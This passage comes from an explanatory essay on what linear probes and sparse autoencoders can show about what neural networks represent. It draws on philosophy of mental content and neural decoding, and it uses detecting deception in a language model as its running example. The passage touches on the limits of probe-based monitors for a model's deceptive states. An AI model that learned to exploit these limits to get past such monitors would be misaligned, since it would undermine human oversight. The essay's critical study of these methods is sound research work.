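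Correlation can't determine which reading is right. Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures, 100 show cows and 20 show horses at night, and the state is active on exactly those 120. Its correlation with "cow" is about 0.90, and its correlation with "cow or horse at night" is 1. If we always chose the meaning with the highest correlation, we would choose the disjunction, and no state could ever be wrong. More pictures would only add cases to the disjunction. Asking what causes the activation doesn't help either, because the horse causes it just as the cow does.

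Automated interpretation works similarly. A description that includes horses in the dark scores higher than "cow", and the procedure never attributes an activation to a mistake by the model. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue that applies the problem to interpretability with the two animals swapped, points out that a good representation of one animal could look polysemantic only because the model is sometimes wrong. The opposite error can also occur if the top passages for a latent are all about cows in daylight. They will suggest the name "cow" even if the latent means "cow or horse in the dark".

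An SAE adds to the problem because its latents only approximate the model's state. As a commenter on the dialogue notes, a "cat" latent that responds to raccoons may reflect a flaw in the model's cat detector or a side effect of the SAE's training. Even if the flaw is in the model, later layers may correct it, so the model as a whole still distinguishes the two animals.

Harding's test for misrepresentation gives a partial answer. If we turn down the "cow" state on a picture of a dark horse and the model then captions it correctly, interpreting the state as "cow" has helped us find a real mistake. But someone who thinks the state means "cow or horse at night" can say that the state was correct and the error arose in later layers, which used it as if it meant "cow". Harding does not claim to settle what determines the state's content, and assumes a task that makes some outputs better than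 others.

### Function, history and consumers

An early reply was that only causes operating under normal conditions fix what a state means, which would exclude horses in the dark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several difficulties with this. One is that a cow in good light activates the state through an image on the retina, so we still need a reason why the state means "cow" and not "cow-shaped retinal image". For a language model, it isn't clear what normal conditions would be, because the obvious candidate, the training text, is full of fiction, jokes and mistakes.

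Most later replies appeal to function. A heart is supposed to pump blood, so one that stops beating has malfunctioned. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains the difference by natural selection. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise. In the same way, a state might have the function of indicating cows and malfunction when it activates for a horse. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic.

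To apply this to a model, we would have to show that training shaped the state as it did because the state responded to cows, or to deception. Researchers have an advantage over biologists here, since they can save copies of a model at different stages of training or retrain it on altered data. But the history that matters is the model's, and a latent's own training history belongs to the SAE. We would first have to show that the latent picks out a state of the model, and then that training shaped that state for the supposed purpose. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce one loss, so individual states may not have separate purposes.

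An internal state may also serve a different purpose from the one we had in mind. One speaker in the *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* dialogue observes that a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words perfectly well, and so making no mistake by the standard it was trained on. Similarly, a state that responds to words about secrets and betrayal may be doing what helped the model predict text, even if it is a poor guide to who is lying.

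Sometimes a state's training history fits more than one account of what it represents. If the training data contained no horses at night, training never rewarded or penalised a response to them, so the state could represent horses or only horses in daylight. The same problem arises with frogs, which snap at small dark things that are usually flies in their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that evolution may have selected the frog's eye for locating flies, or for locating black dots that happened to be flies.

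Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises a different objection. Swampman is physically identical to an ordinary person but has none of that person's history. If content depended on evolutionary history alone, his thoughts would be about nothing. The AI equivalent is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained model. A model using those numbers would behave identically to the trained one, and it seems odd to deny that it represents the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Nicholas Shea's theory as a response because it relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements. Shea allows learning as well as natural selection to establish a system's task. That suits neural networks, though Harding notes that a modern language model goes through several kinds of training with different objectives, and it is unclear which should count.

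On consumer-based accounts, what a state represents depends on what the rest of the system does with it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Each call represents the situation in which the listeners' response would help them survive. If a monkey gives the eagle alarm when a harmless bird flies over, the call still means "eagle" and is wrong, because harmless birds are no reason to look up.

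The later layers of the model are the consumers of a latent's state. If the state activates on a dark horse and the model then predicts udders and mooing, the later layers are using the state as "cow", and the state was wrong. If the model divides its predictions between cows and horses, the state is better read as "cow or horse". One commenter on the dialogue suggests a similar test that doesn't appeal to purpose, which is to ask what the observer expects to see when someone points a flashlight at the animal. For deception, we could check whether the active state makes the model predict that the speaker's statement will turn out to be false, or that the speaker will avoid questions about it. If the state only makes words like "betrayal" more likely, its content is closer to a genre than to deception.

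This reply is probably the most useful for interpretability, because researchers can test it on a finished model. It doesn't remove every ambiguity, since snapping is as good a response to "food" as to "fly". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this problem for naturalistic theories, and reports a consensus that none is convincing. But some of the ambiguity is harmless. Anyone monitoring a model needs to know whether a state means "lie" or "sinister vocabulary", but the difference between "lie" and "statement the speaker knows to be false" hardly matters.

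### Decoding from the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate. They train classifiers on brain recordings to predict, for example, what a person is looking at, and often take success as evidence of what the recorded part of the brain represents. Vilarroya (2013), in *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, listed this among the assumptions that still needed support. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, called it the decoder's dictum and argued that it is false. *Canonical template tracking*, a more recent brain-imaging paper, still treats better-than-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations.

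The usual defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, as a neuron could, so the next neuron can read any property that the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that the brain need not read the property that way, or at all. Linear classifiers are "greedy" in that they exploit any difference between the conditions, including accidents of how the data are laid out.

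Their best example is visual motion. The brain area V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells encode the direction of movement. In V1, an earlier visual area, fewer than half the cells are sensitive to motion. Yet in one brain-scanning study, classifiers were 86% accurate in V1 and only 65% accurate in V5/MT+, so ranking the areas by decodability would wrongly suggest that V1 is the one specialised for motion. Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that an area doesn't represent it. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain face areas strongly represent whose face the animal sees, but classifiers could not recover this from scans of the same areas.

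Decoding provides somewhat stronger evidence when it is linked to behaviour. In a study of shape recognition, one visual area contained decodable information about the shape's category when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. Earlier visual areas contained it in both cases, which suggests that people were not relying on those areas for the answer. Ritchie and colleagues still consider such evidence insufficient, because a brain area may hold information that merely correlates with what the brain uses.

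Some of these problems are specific to brain scans, which blur together the activity of many neurons. Researchers can read a language model's activations exactly. But a linear probe trained on either kind of data will use any information that improves its predictions.

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, is more favourable to neuroscientists' talk of representation. He argues that an intelligent system must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, because there are too many possible inputs to memorise a response to each. This is a reason to expect representations in brains and neural networks, but it doesn't establish what any particular one represents. Poldrack describes the dispute over the "fusiform face area", which responds strongly to faces, but also to cars in car experts and to birds in bird-watchers. It may therefore represent whatever a person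 is expert at telling apart. A statistical model that includes both faces and expertise can help separate the two, but can't rule out a third property that the researcher left out.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, try to organise the evidence. For a neural response $r$, a feature of interest $C$ and other features $n$, they define

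$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(C;r)}{H(C)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(C;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid C)}{H(r \mid C)}.$$

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. A latent might have four values, one each for deceptive crime stories, honest crime stories, other deceptive texts and other honest texts, all equally common. The value shows whether a text is deceptive, so the latent's sensitivity is 1. Only one of its two bits of information concerns deception, so its specificity is 0.5. Genre accounts for all the variation in the value among deceptive texts and among honest ones, so its invariance is 0. The latent would still score perfectly on decoding accuracy, which measures only sensitivity.

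Pohl and colleagues' fourth dimension, functionality, is whether later processes use the information, and showing this requires causal evidence. For example, when experimenters stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys, the monkeys' reports shifted towards the direction of motion those neurons respond to most strongly. Pohl and colleagues note that single studies rarely cover all four dimensions, so a strong case for a representation has to combine several studies.

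### Doing without a definition

Andrew Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, doubts that scientists need a definition of representation and asks what the idea helps them do. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This lets them use what they know about the moon to work out how the gears behave, without deciding whether a gear really represents anything. Neuroscientists, he argues, similarly use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. Richmond calls his approach methodological nominalism. He allows that representation may be a real property, but argues that we don't need to identify it to understand why these explanations work.

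On this view, the disjunction problem no longer matters much. Suppose a brain area responds to a fake face that nobody could tell from a real one. Richmond asks what we can learn from the response about how the brain recognises faces, whereas philosophers would ask whether the area is wrong about a face or right about a face-like object. If the response is an uninteresting lapse, scientists can call it a misrepresentation and leave it out of their model, just as mineralogists set aside imperfect crystals. If it helps explain how the process works, they should include it. We could treat the dark horses either way, depending on what we were trying to explain about the image model.

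This does not make every label acceptable. Activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates both with where the mouse is and with which way it is about to turn. Richmond thinks "location" is the better description, because the activity correlates with turning only because the mouse tends to move to one side first. By the same standard, the label "deception" would have to explain the model's processing better than "secrecy" or "crime vocabulary" does. A commenter on the *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* dialogue similarly treats the name of the Golden Gate Bridge latent as shorthand for predictions about what will happen if researchers remove or amplify the latent.

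The deflationary view fits much interpretability research that aims to predict and change what a model does. It is less satisfying if we want to know whether a model really represented an honest statement as a lie, because on this view the answer depends partly on what we are trying to explain. Researchers would still need much the same interventions as Harding's test for use to show that "deception" belongs in a good causal model of the network.

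## What a successful linear probe can establish

Information is by far the easiest of Harding's three criteria to test, because testing it requires only labelled examples and a probe. Many studies test only this criterion. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a strong form of the assumption behind such work, that a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict the property from the model's activations.

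A short argument shows that the "if" half of this assumption is false for linear probes:

1. In a random network with enough units, a linear probe can accurately read out almost any property that varies smoothly with the input.
2. A random network does not represent all those properties.
3. An accurate linear probe is therefore not enough to show that a network represents a property.

Step 1 is a mathematical result. Step 2 depends on what representation requires. If it requires that later layers use the state, or that training gave the state a function, a network with random weights doesn't meet the requirement. If we said that the network represents whatever a probe can read from it, "represents" would mean only "makes decodable".

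Random units can still become part of a representation, since engineers can freeze a random layer and train later layers to rely on it. But a probe on the random layer would be equally accurate before and after that training, so its accuracy can't show whether anything uses the layer.

Researchers came to this argument gradually, and they suspected the probe before they suspected the network.

### Random labels

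A powerful enough probe might learn a task by itself, with little help from the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "run" is assigned the label for adjectives, every "run" in the data counts as an adjective. A probe can do well at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

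A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The linear probe's selectivity is therefore 26.0 points and the neural network's is 4.5, so the neural network's success on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

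Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear part-of-speech probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, against 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Their explanation is that words are easier to recognise in the untrained network's activations, and that knowing the word is usually enough to identify its part of speech.

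A selectivity of 20.6 points is high, and the layers that produced it had learned nothing, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. The control score doesn't measure the probe alone, either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a random model instead of a trained one, so the score also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words in the activations.

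The method is also hard to apply to a concept like deception. Random labels work for words because the same words turn up again in new sentences, whereas whole texts rarely recur. If a researcher shuffles the labels among texts, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, so even a probe that responds to something other than deception will easily beat the control.

### A layer holds no more information than its input

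Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy. Let $S$ be a sentence, $x$ its activations and $C$ a property such as part of speech. The model computes $x$ from $S$ alone, and computation cannot add information about $C$, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, it is also possible in principle to work back from $x$ to $S$, so nothing is lost. Together these give

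$$I(C;x) = I(C;S).$$

BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. The same is true of an untrained network, because it will almost certainly give different sentences different activations too. Whatever a text reveals about deception is also present, in this sense, before the model does any useful processing. Taken literally, Harding's information criterion is therefore trivially met by a whole layer.

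Neuroscientists call a version of this problem "decoding from the retina". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that an unlimited decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, although the retina does not recognise objects.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information their best probes extracted from BERT in eleven languages. Their baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT provided more information than fastText in only five languages, and always less than 9% more. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the largest gain was 12%, in English. Some of the gains for parts of speech were negative, which the theory rules out. Real probes can produce negative gains because they learn from limited data and cannot extract all the information present. Pimentel and colleagues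 concluded that researchers should focus on how easily a probe can extract a property, and that this requires a rigorous definition of ease.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had recently proposed a definition that helps here. It starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use. The usable information is

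$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid x),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid x)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves with access to $x$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the lowest without it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions, it is $R^2$, the share of the property's variation that a regression explains, multiplied by the property's variance. A linear probe therefore measures the information available to a linear reader.

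Computation can increase usable information, unlike Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains the same information as the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Similarly, a linear probe can sometimes read a property from a network's later layers that it could not read from earlier ones.

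Random processing can make a concept linearly readable, so a network in which this has happened need not have learned to do it. For example, no linear classifier can reliably detect whether two numbers have the same sign. But if we pass the numbers through a few hundred random ReLU units, a weighted sum of the outputs can give the right answer nearly every time.

### Random units

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, make this a general objection. They study image models and use "factors" to mean the quantities that generate an image, such as each object's position. Their argument uses a result that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007.

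Let $u$ be an image with $k$ factors $c_1(u), \dots, c_k(u)$, and let $\psi_\omega(u)$ be the output of a unit whose weights $\omega$ are random. The result applies to factors that are weighted averages over all the units we might have drawn:

$$c_j(u) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(u)\big].$$

Suppose we draw $m$ units and average their outputs with the weights $\beta_j$. This works like an opinion poll, in which the average over a random sample approaches the average over the population, and the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Let $K$ be the largest output a unit can have, and let $R^2$ here stand for an upper limit on the average of $\beta_j^2$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, some linear readout recovers all $k$ factors with a total squared error of at most $\epsilon$ once

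$$m \ge \frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

With two factors and $K = R = 1$, 4,000 units are enough for an error of 0.01 with 95% probability. The derivation doesn't involve training the network. Everything specific to the factor is in the readout weights, which a probe learns from the labels.

The limit $R$ reflects how complicated the property is when built out of random units. It may be modest for an object's position in a simple picture, but for deception in a text it could be so large that no random network of realistic size would support a successful probe. The proposition therefore refutes the general inference from readout to representation. It doesn't show that any particular successful probe would also have succeeded on a random network, so that has to be tested.

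### A linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues suspect that people who report a successful probe often have something stronger in mind, namely that the factors are the main axes along which the network organises its inputs. They call a network of this kind a linear world model. Let $\tilde{c}$ be the factors after rescaling, so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A network is a linear world model with residual level $\sigma^2$ if

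$$x = W\tilde{c} + \mu + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[e\,\tilde{c}^{\top}\big] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 \lVert W \rVert_F^2.$$

Here $W$ is a fixed matrix, $\mu$ is a constant, and $e$ is the part of the activation that is not linear in the factors. The factors contribute variance $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$, and $\sigma^2$ limits how large $e$ may be relative to that variance.

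Suppose an activation consists of 100 uncorrelated, equal-variance numbers, two of which are the factors. A linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, but they account for only 2% of the activation's variance. This network would pass any probing test, but it is very far from being a linear world model.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to tell the difference. One of them, reverse predictivity, reverses the regression to predict the whole activation from the factors. Its score, reverse $R^2$, is the explained variance that researchers report for SAEs, but computed with the best linear prediction from the factors instead of the SAE's reconstruction. In the example it equals 0.02. Since $k$ factors can explain no more variance than the $k$ directions in which activations vary most, Kutluozen and colleagues also report the score as a share of that maximum.

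Spectral concentration uses only those leading directions, the principal components. It rescales them to equal variance and measures how much of each is a linear function of the factors. To test transfer, the researcher trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as pictures in a different style. A linear world model should do well on all three tests.

Kutluozen and colleagues tried the tests on an artificial problem whose two factors were the coordinates of a point in a square. A frozen random layer turned the point into 256 numbers, and a small network computed activations from those. In networks with random weights, the ordinary, or forward, $R^2$ was close to 1 by a width of about 100 units, but reverse $R^2$ stayed near 0.2 even in much wider networks. They then trained networks to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with a penalty on large weights.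 At a width of 1,024, these networks had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99. The other tests separated trained from random networks less clearly at that width. Random networks scored 0.71 on spectral concentration, and 0.89 when a probe trained on points near the centre of the square was tested on points further out.

Without the penalty, the trained network again had a forward $R^2$ of 1.00, but its reverse $R^2$ fell to 0.78. Both networks were trained only to report the coordinates, and both did so almost perfectly, so by any standard based on use they represent the coordinates equally well. The scores probably differ because reading a direction with little variance takes large weights, which the penalty discourages.

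### Six vision transformers

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, undersea and Wild West. Each scene contains four people and two animals, whose positions give twelve factors. They compared six pretrained vision transformers with random networks of the same design, and added an older kind of network, ResNet-50. They also ran some of the tests directly on the images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. In each cell below, the pretrained network's score comes before the random network's. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions for probes trained on one style and tested on the other.

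| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Transfer between styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
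| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | not tested |

Random transformers of this size score lower than trained ones on forward $R^2$, so these networks are still some way from the limit in the proposition. The measured gap depends on how carefully one fits the probe. The random version of the DINOv3 base model scored 0.33 with a fixed probe setting, and tuning the probe doubled this to 0.66. An experimenter who didn't tune the baseline would have greatly overestimated the effect of training.

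Reverse $R^2$ separates trained from random transformers far more sharply, but even in trained transformers the factors explain only about a quarter to two-fifths of the maximum variance they could. Kutluozen and colleagues place the trained transformers between a collection of random units and a linear world model. They found similar results on photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, such as hair colour, where the share of the maximum explained was 0.28 to 0.36 after training and 0.07 to 0.11 before.

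A linear probe reads the positions from raw pixels, shown in the bottom row of the table, better than from any of the networks, and the pixels also reach a larger share of the ceiling than any of the six transformers. Much of the structure that the test finds in a trained network is therefore already present in the image. On two standard sets of very simple images, random versions of the DINOv3 base model had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and 0.67, against 0.09 and 0.11 for the trained one. A few factors account for most of the differences between pixels in such images, and a random network that stays close to its input preserves this structure. Kutluozen and colleagues accordingly treat a high score on their tests as necessary for a linear world model but not sufficient to establish one.

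The ResNet-50 row is a problem for attempts to rescue probing by counting a concept as represented only if it is more decodable than in a random network. The random ResNet-50 allowed slightly better decoding than the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because its random version is hard to set up fairly. But under this rule, the trained network would not represent positions, even though a probe can read them from it with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Better decoding from a random network seems to be the wrong reason to deny that the trained network represents them.

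### Concepts that would fail these tests

A network can also represent a concept without being a linear world model of it. Suppose an activation has 1,000 directions, and one of them is 1 for the 1% of texts that are deceptive and 0 for the rest, so its variance is about 0.01. If each of the other directions has a variance of 1, deception's reverse $R^2$ is about 0.00001, and its share of the ceiling is only 0.01. Yet the next layer could read this direction perfectly with one large weight, and the model might depend on it for deceptive texts.

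Superposition, if it occurs in language models, would make such cases normal, because thousands of rarely active concepts would share the same space. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration underweight sparse and low-variance directions, and they suggest that transfer tests or an SAE would detect these better. The linear world model is therefore a poor standard for a single concept in a language model and is better suited to claims about what a network mainly encodes.

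Curved encodings also score badly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several that researchers have found, including circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers. If activations place the seven days evenly around a circle and contain nothing else, a linear probe for the day's number, from 1 to 7, has an $R^2$ of about 0.66, and reverse $R^2$ is about 0.33. If we instead describe each day by its sine and cosine on the circle, both scores are 1. Kutluozen and colleagues met this problem on the standard sets of simple images, where changing the numerical coding of the factors reversed the comparison between trained and random networks in two of six cases.

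Lee and colleagues describe a well-known example with forward probes, in which researchers trained a network on games of Othello, a board game with black and white stones, and tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes for "black" and "white" reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, because the activations encoded the board relative to the player whose turn it was. The "only if" half of the assumption also fails, since a linear probe can miss information that the activations encode in a slightly different form. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

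### What the next layer could read

The best argument for linear probes, which neuroscientists also make for decoding, is that the next stage could compute the same weighted sum as the probe. If deception is linearly decodable at layer 10, layer 11 can extract it with little computation, whereas extracting an encrypted message would take much more. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes to more powerful ones. But the same argument applies equally to a random network, so a successful probe shows only that the information is available.

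Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) refined the idea in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They argue that a probe should have exactly the same form as a component if we want to know what that component could extract. They tested this with attention heads, which determine how much each token in a language model draws on each other token. New heads trained to predict a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's activations extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the tree. Heads extracted much less from an untrained network's activations, so training had made syntax available to this kind of probe.

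The same paper then examined BERT's own heads. None of them computed weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Several heads might compute the tree together, and Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether BERT uses the information. Even a probe of exactly the right form therefore measures what a component could do, which may differ from what it does.

To infer that a model uses information because that information is available, a defender of probes needs another premise, such as that training would not have made a concept linearly readable unless later layers needed it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) provide relevant evidence in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They followed 12 concepts, such as part of speech and type of named entity, through the training of two small language models. At each of 19 points, they trained linear probes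 and measured how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to small changes along the probes' directions, compared with directions from probes trained on random labels.

After the earliest steps of training, the loss was more sensitive to the concept directions than to the control directions in about 90% of measurements in the larger model. This supports the premise as a rule of thumb. But the sensitivity usually peaked before decodability rose fastest, and for several concepts it then declined while decodability stayed high. These gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, and removing a concept altogether could have a different effect.

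Linear decodability can therefore be part of the evidence that a model represents a concept, but that conclusion depends mostly on further premises. A comparison with random networks supports the premise that training made the concept readable. Transfer to new conditions supports the premise that the probe detects the concept rather than a peculiarity of one dataset, although labels that mix two concepts can make the results misleading in every condition. The premise that later layers use the information needs evidence from interventions, however accurate the probe is.

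### Task progress in a robot

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, turn these distinctions into three definitions. They worked with π0.5, a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, but the definitions apply to any network:

- A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new examples of the same kind as the training examples.
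- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after the researcher changes an input on which the property depends.
- It is steerable if shifting the activation along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the property had really changed.

A strong test of a deception probe could reuse the sentence "I was at home all evening" and change only what the earlier text shows about where the speaker was, whereas testing on more texts from the same collection would be weak.

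Bhardwaj and colleagues studied task progress, which they defined as the fraction of time remaining, so it falls from 1 to 0. A linear probe predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.95. More powerful probes also did much better on the true labels than on shuffled ones. But when the researchers changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept images of the arm moving the pear, the linear probe's output hardly changed. Its predictions apparently depended only on the images.

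They then trained a probe at a later layer with such mismatched examples included, all labelled as having made no progress. Its output responded to the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary examples was only 0.33. This result doesn't meet their definition of strong decodability, because the probe had seen swapped instructions in training. The probe could also have succeeded by combining elapsed time with a signal that the instruction and the scene don't match.

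To test steering, they shifted the activation $x$ along the probe's weights $w$ by just enough to change the probe's reading by a chosen amount $\Delta$:

$$x' = x + \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

A shift equivalent to 20% of the task did not change the output of probes at later layers or make the arm's movements resemble those from later in the task. The experiment covered only one direction, one layer and one shift size, so a different intervention might still work.

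Bhardwaj and colleagues could still use the probe to raise an alarm when progress stalled because of noise, blur or a blocked camera. It scored 0.96 at telling disturbed runs from normal ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did better than detectors trained on other kinds of disturbance. Such an alarm needs only a signal that is reliable in the conditions where people use it.

The robot's behavior also depended little on its instructions. When Bhardwaj and colleagues named a different fruit, the arm still reached for the original one in all ten trials. When they swapped the positions of two fruits, it grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 trials. The probe trained on mismatched examples is the better candidate for measuring progress on the requested task, but the original probe, whose output barely depended on the instruction, may be closer to what the model itself tracks.

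## What reconstruction keeps and what single features carry

A linear probe scores an activation for a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries. If we run an SAE on the same activation, we can calculate how much of that score comes from each latent and how much from the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Splitting a probe's score

Let $e$ be the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, and write $b$ for the decoder's offset. Then $x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$, and multiplying by the probe's direction $w$ gives

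$$w \cdot x = \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b + w \cdot e.$$

The term $w \cdot b$ is the same for every text. Each $z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ is one latent's contribution, and $w \cdot e$ is the part of the score that no latent contributes. The equation holds exactly for any linear probe and any SAE.

Suppose an SAE has no reconstruction error and a hundred of its latents relate to deception, such as alibis, forged signatures or secret meetings. Each latent is either 0 or 1, and adds $w \cdot d_i = 0.1$ to the score when active. Every deceptive text activates twenty of them and scores 2.0, while every honest text activates five and scores 0.5, so a threshold of 1 separates the two perfectly. But if all hundred latents are active equally often within each kind of text, any one of them is active in only 20% of the deceptive texts and 5% of the honest ones.

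AUC, a common score for such detectors, is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the probe's AUC is 1 and each latent's is 0.575. Deception is fully decodable from the latents, but no single latent measures it. Renaming the latents would not help, because the quantity that tracks deception is a weighted sum and the SAE has no latent for that sum.

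Real SAEs spread concepts out in at least two ways. In splitting, several latents each cover part of a concept. In absorption, a specialised latent takes over some of a broader latent's cases, so a "deception" latent might stay off whenever a "forgery" latent is on. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent.

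The information can also be missing from the latents altogether. Suppose an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly except along one direction, which holds 1% of the variance and is the only one that carries information about deception. Explained variance is 99%, well above the 65% minimum that Templeton and colleagues reported. A probe on the raw activations still works perfectly, but everything it uses is in $w \cdot e$, so a probe on the latents does no better than chance. Losing a rare concept can lower explained variance even less. In the earlier example of an activation with 1,000 directions, dropping the one that marked the deceptive 1% of texts would lower it by only 0.001 percentage points.

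Dropping a concept can lower the training loss because of the sparsity penalty. If a concept appears with strength $v$ along a direction perpendicular to all the others, a latent with value $z$ and a unit vector in that direction adds $(v - z)^2 + \lambda z$ to the loss. This is smallest at $z = v - \lambda/2$, which understates the concept's strength, or at $z = 0$ if $v$ is below $\lambda/2$, which removes the concept. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it loses a concept whenever $K$ other latents have larger values.

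Two ratios in *AdaptiveK* (2025) distinguish concepts that are lost from concepts that are spread across many latents. The first is probe accuracy on all latents divided by probe accuracy on the original activations, which indicates how much information survives. The second is probe accuracy on the few best latents divided by probe accuracy on all of them, which indicates how concentrated that information is. The hundred latents would have a perfect first ratio and a low second one, while the SAE that dropped the deception direction would have a low first ratio.

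### Probes on latents and probes on activations

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets. Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence implies another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They reasoned that if latents correspond to concepts, a probe trained on latents should do better when data is scarce or poor.

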